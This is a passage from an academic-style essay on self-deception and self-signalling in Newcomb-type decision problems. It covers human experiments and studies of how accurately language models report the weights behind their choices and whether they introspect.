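For example, suppose that half of all people have healthy hearts, but 80% of people who naturally hold on for a long time have them. A woman who is certain that she chose to hold on should remain 50% confident that her heart is healthy. If she is certain that her body determined the result, she should be 80% confident. If she gives the two explanations equal weight, she should be 65% confident. By lowering the weight she gives to her own choice from 0.9 to 0.5, she raises her confidence from 53% to 65% without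 learning anything about her heart.

Stern's agent, who is unsure whether its act is an intervention, divides its belief in much the same way. But that agent is supposed to base the weights on the evidence, whereas self-deceivers base them partly on what they would like to conclude. Someone who wants to believe the million is in the box could exaggerate the chance that the scanner predicted she would one-box.

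In the first experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach and colleagues found that women changed their tolerance of pain when it supposedly indicated their future skin quality. This is close to a replication of the cold-water study, but with a different trait. The second experiment used a search task that supposedly revealed self-control. People changed their performance to suggest that they had good self-control, and misrepresented how much effort they had put in.

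A false report of effort might be an ordinary lie to impress the experimenter. It counts as self-deception only if the person also sincerely accepts a flattering conclusion. Researchers usually find out what people accept by asking them, and someone who lies about effort may also lie about the conclusion.

### Self-signalling

A rival account treats good news as one of the things people want from an act. Bodner and Prelec introduced this model, called self-signalling, in 1995. It applies when a person cares about a characteristic of their own that introspection can't reveal but their acts might. Write θ for the characteristic, θ° for its actual value, and x for the act. The total utility of the act is then

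V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

The first term, u, is the value of the act itself, such as the discomfort of staying in the water. In the second term, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that the characteristic has the value θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability the person gives to that value after seeing what they have done. The sum adds this up over all possible values, and λ is the weight that the person places on such news. (The formula leaves out a constant for how the person felt about themselves beforehand, because it is the same for every act.)

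The model divides the mind into two processes. One has access to the person's real motives and chooses the act with the highest total utility. The other sees only the act and infers what it reveals. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec consider two rules the second process might follow. Under the *face-value* rule, it assumes the person acted only for u. Under the *rational* rule, it takes into account that the person also wanted good news.

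The two rules have different effects in the cold-water experiment. Suppose half of all people have healthy hearts and can easily last 60 seconds, while the other half have bad hearts and naturally stop at 40. Lasting 60 seconds causes someone with a bad heart 3 units of pain. Being certain of a healthy heart feels 10 units better than being certain of a bad one, and λ is 1.

| Rule | Confidence after 60 seconds | Total utility of lasting 60 seconds | Total utility of stopping at 40 |
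|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | 100% | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| Rational | 50% | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |

Under the face-value rule, a person with a bad heart holds on and feels reassured. Under the rational rule, everyone holds on, so lasting 60 seconds provides no reassurance and confidence stays at 50%. People still hold on because stopping early would prove that their heart is bad.

This could explain why someone would repeat a claim they don't believe. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had made little progress in six years and announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend contradicted her, she threw her sherry in his face. Saying that she would finish may have given her little confidence, but saying that she wouldn't would have been convincing evidence that she wouldn't. Likewise, an agent might keep telling itself "I will one-box", even if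 this made it no more confident that it would, because admitting the opposite would be worse news.

Self-signalling resembles EDT in using probabilities conditional on the act, but EDT's formula doesn't include the person's actual characteristic, θ°. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem wants the million, whereas a self-signaller wants to feel reassured, and the act causes that feeling. CDT could therefore recommend staying in the water if the relief were worth the pain. So even if the students changed their tolerance to get good news, this doesn't show that they followed EDT.

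### A test with money at stake

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested self-signalling with 85 Princeton students who did not know Korean characters. In the first phase, the students classified 100 of these characters as looking more male or more female. In the second phase, they saw the same characters in a new order. They guessed before each one appeared whether it would look male or female, then classified it again. They earned two cents for each guess or classification that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group.

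A student who has guessed "male" may then see a character that looks female. She can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing the classification doesn't make her guess correct and will probably cost her two cents, but it lets her feel that she is guessing well.

Some students competed for a $40 bonus for the most accurate guesses, and the others for the same bonus for the most accurate classifications in the second phase. The model predicts more self-deception when the bonus is for guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec measured self-deception by counting how often students made reversals of their original classification that matched their guess. People also reverse their classifications by accident, so they used reversals that went against the guess as a baseline.

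| Bonus | Reversals that agreed with the guess | Reversals that went against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| For guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

Both groups' classifications leaned towards their guesses, and the lean was more than twice as large in the group whose bonus depended on guessing. A tendency to repeat the last key pressed could also produce this pattern. The comparison between the groups doesn't rule that out, because the bonus for classifications gave students in the other group a reason to resist the tendency.

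The students' confidence ratings are harder to explain in this way. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after a classification that agreed with their guess. The most biased students didn't, but they tended to lose confidence after a classification that disagreed. The rational rule predicts this for people who aim only to avoid bad news. The most biased students' classifications agreed with their own random guesses 76% of the time, which ought to have made them suspicious. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that these students were more aware of their bias, but didn't measure awareness directly.

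The bias also reduced accuracy. The most biased students had been the most accurate in the first phase, getting 66.2% of classifications right, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second.

### What language models report about their choices

A language model's reports are easier to check, because researchers can train the model to choose in a known way. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, using a method that Plunkett and colleagues had introduced in 2025. One character, for example, chooses between washing machines by giving particular weights to five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers picked these weights at random and trained the models only on the resulting choices.

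The researchers then inferred each model's weights from its choices and asked it in separate conversations what the weights were. Early in training, their largest model already chose well, but the correlation between its reported and actual weights was only 0.25. Later in training the correlation reached 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights. Smaller models learned to choose about as well without learning to report accurately. A model can therefore choose in a stable way and still describe inaccurately how it chooses.

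A model can report an internal state accurately without inspecting it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just use them to do the task.

Singh and colleagues found that one type of earlier study doesn't meet the first condition. In these studies, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. In another study, models had to detect when researchers had altered their activations. This test meets the first condition because the alteration doesn't appear in the input, but Singh and colleagues think it leaves the second condition open. They added cases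 in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its activations. Four models often mistook these cases for direct alterations, so the models may have been detecting only that something was odd.

Singh and colleagues think the 2025 study of decision weights controlled well for guessing from the input. But Plunkett and colleagues, who ran the study, acknowledged that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring their states as they answered. This might not matter for prediction, since stored knowledge of how an agent usually chooses can still accurately describe its disposition.

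Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for signs that a report is accurate. They estimated how much each trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the patterns match exactly. This suggests that accurate reporters use some of the same parts to choose and to report. However, all the accurate reporters were built on a model from late in training and all the inaccurate ones on a model from early in training, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference.

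### Reports when a scan decides the payoff

The studies of language models tested how accurately the models described their choices, but there was no predictor to reward them, and they gained nothing by giving one description over another. In the experiments with people, the participants often had a reason to want a particular result, but no scan determined what they received. Shafir and Tversky's staged Newcomb problem came closer to a predictor that reads internal states, since the participants believed that a program had predicted their choices, but the program supposedly used their answers to earlier questions instead of a scan.

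None of these experiments tested what agents say about themselves when they know that a scan of their internal state will decide their payoff. To test this, an experimenter could scan participants before they choose between taking one box and taking both, and ask them what they intend to do. Some participants would know that the predictor used only the scan, others that it used only their answer, and the rest that it used both. If people lie only when it pays, two-boxers should be honest in the first group and say that they will one-box in the second. After filling the boxes, the experimenter could ask everyone again in private. A participant who changed her answer probably lied the first time, while one who repeated "one box" and then took both may have been sincerely mistaken.
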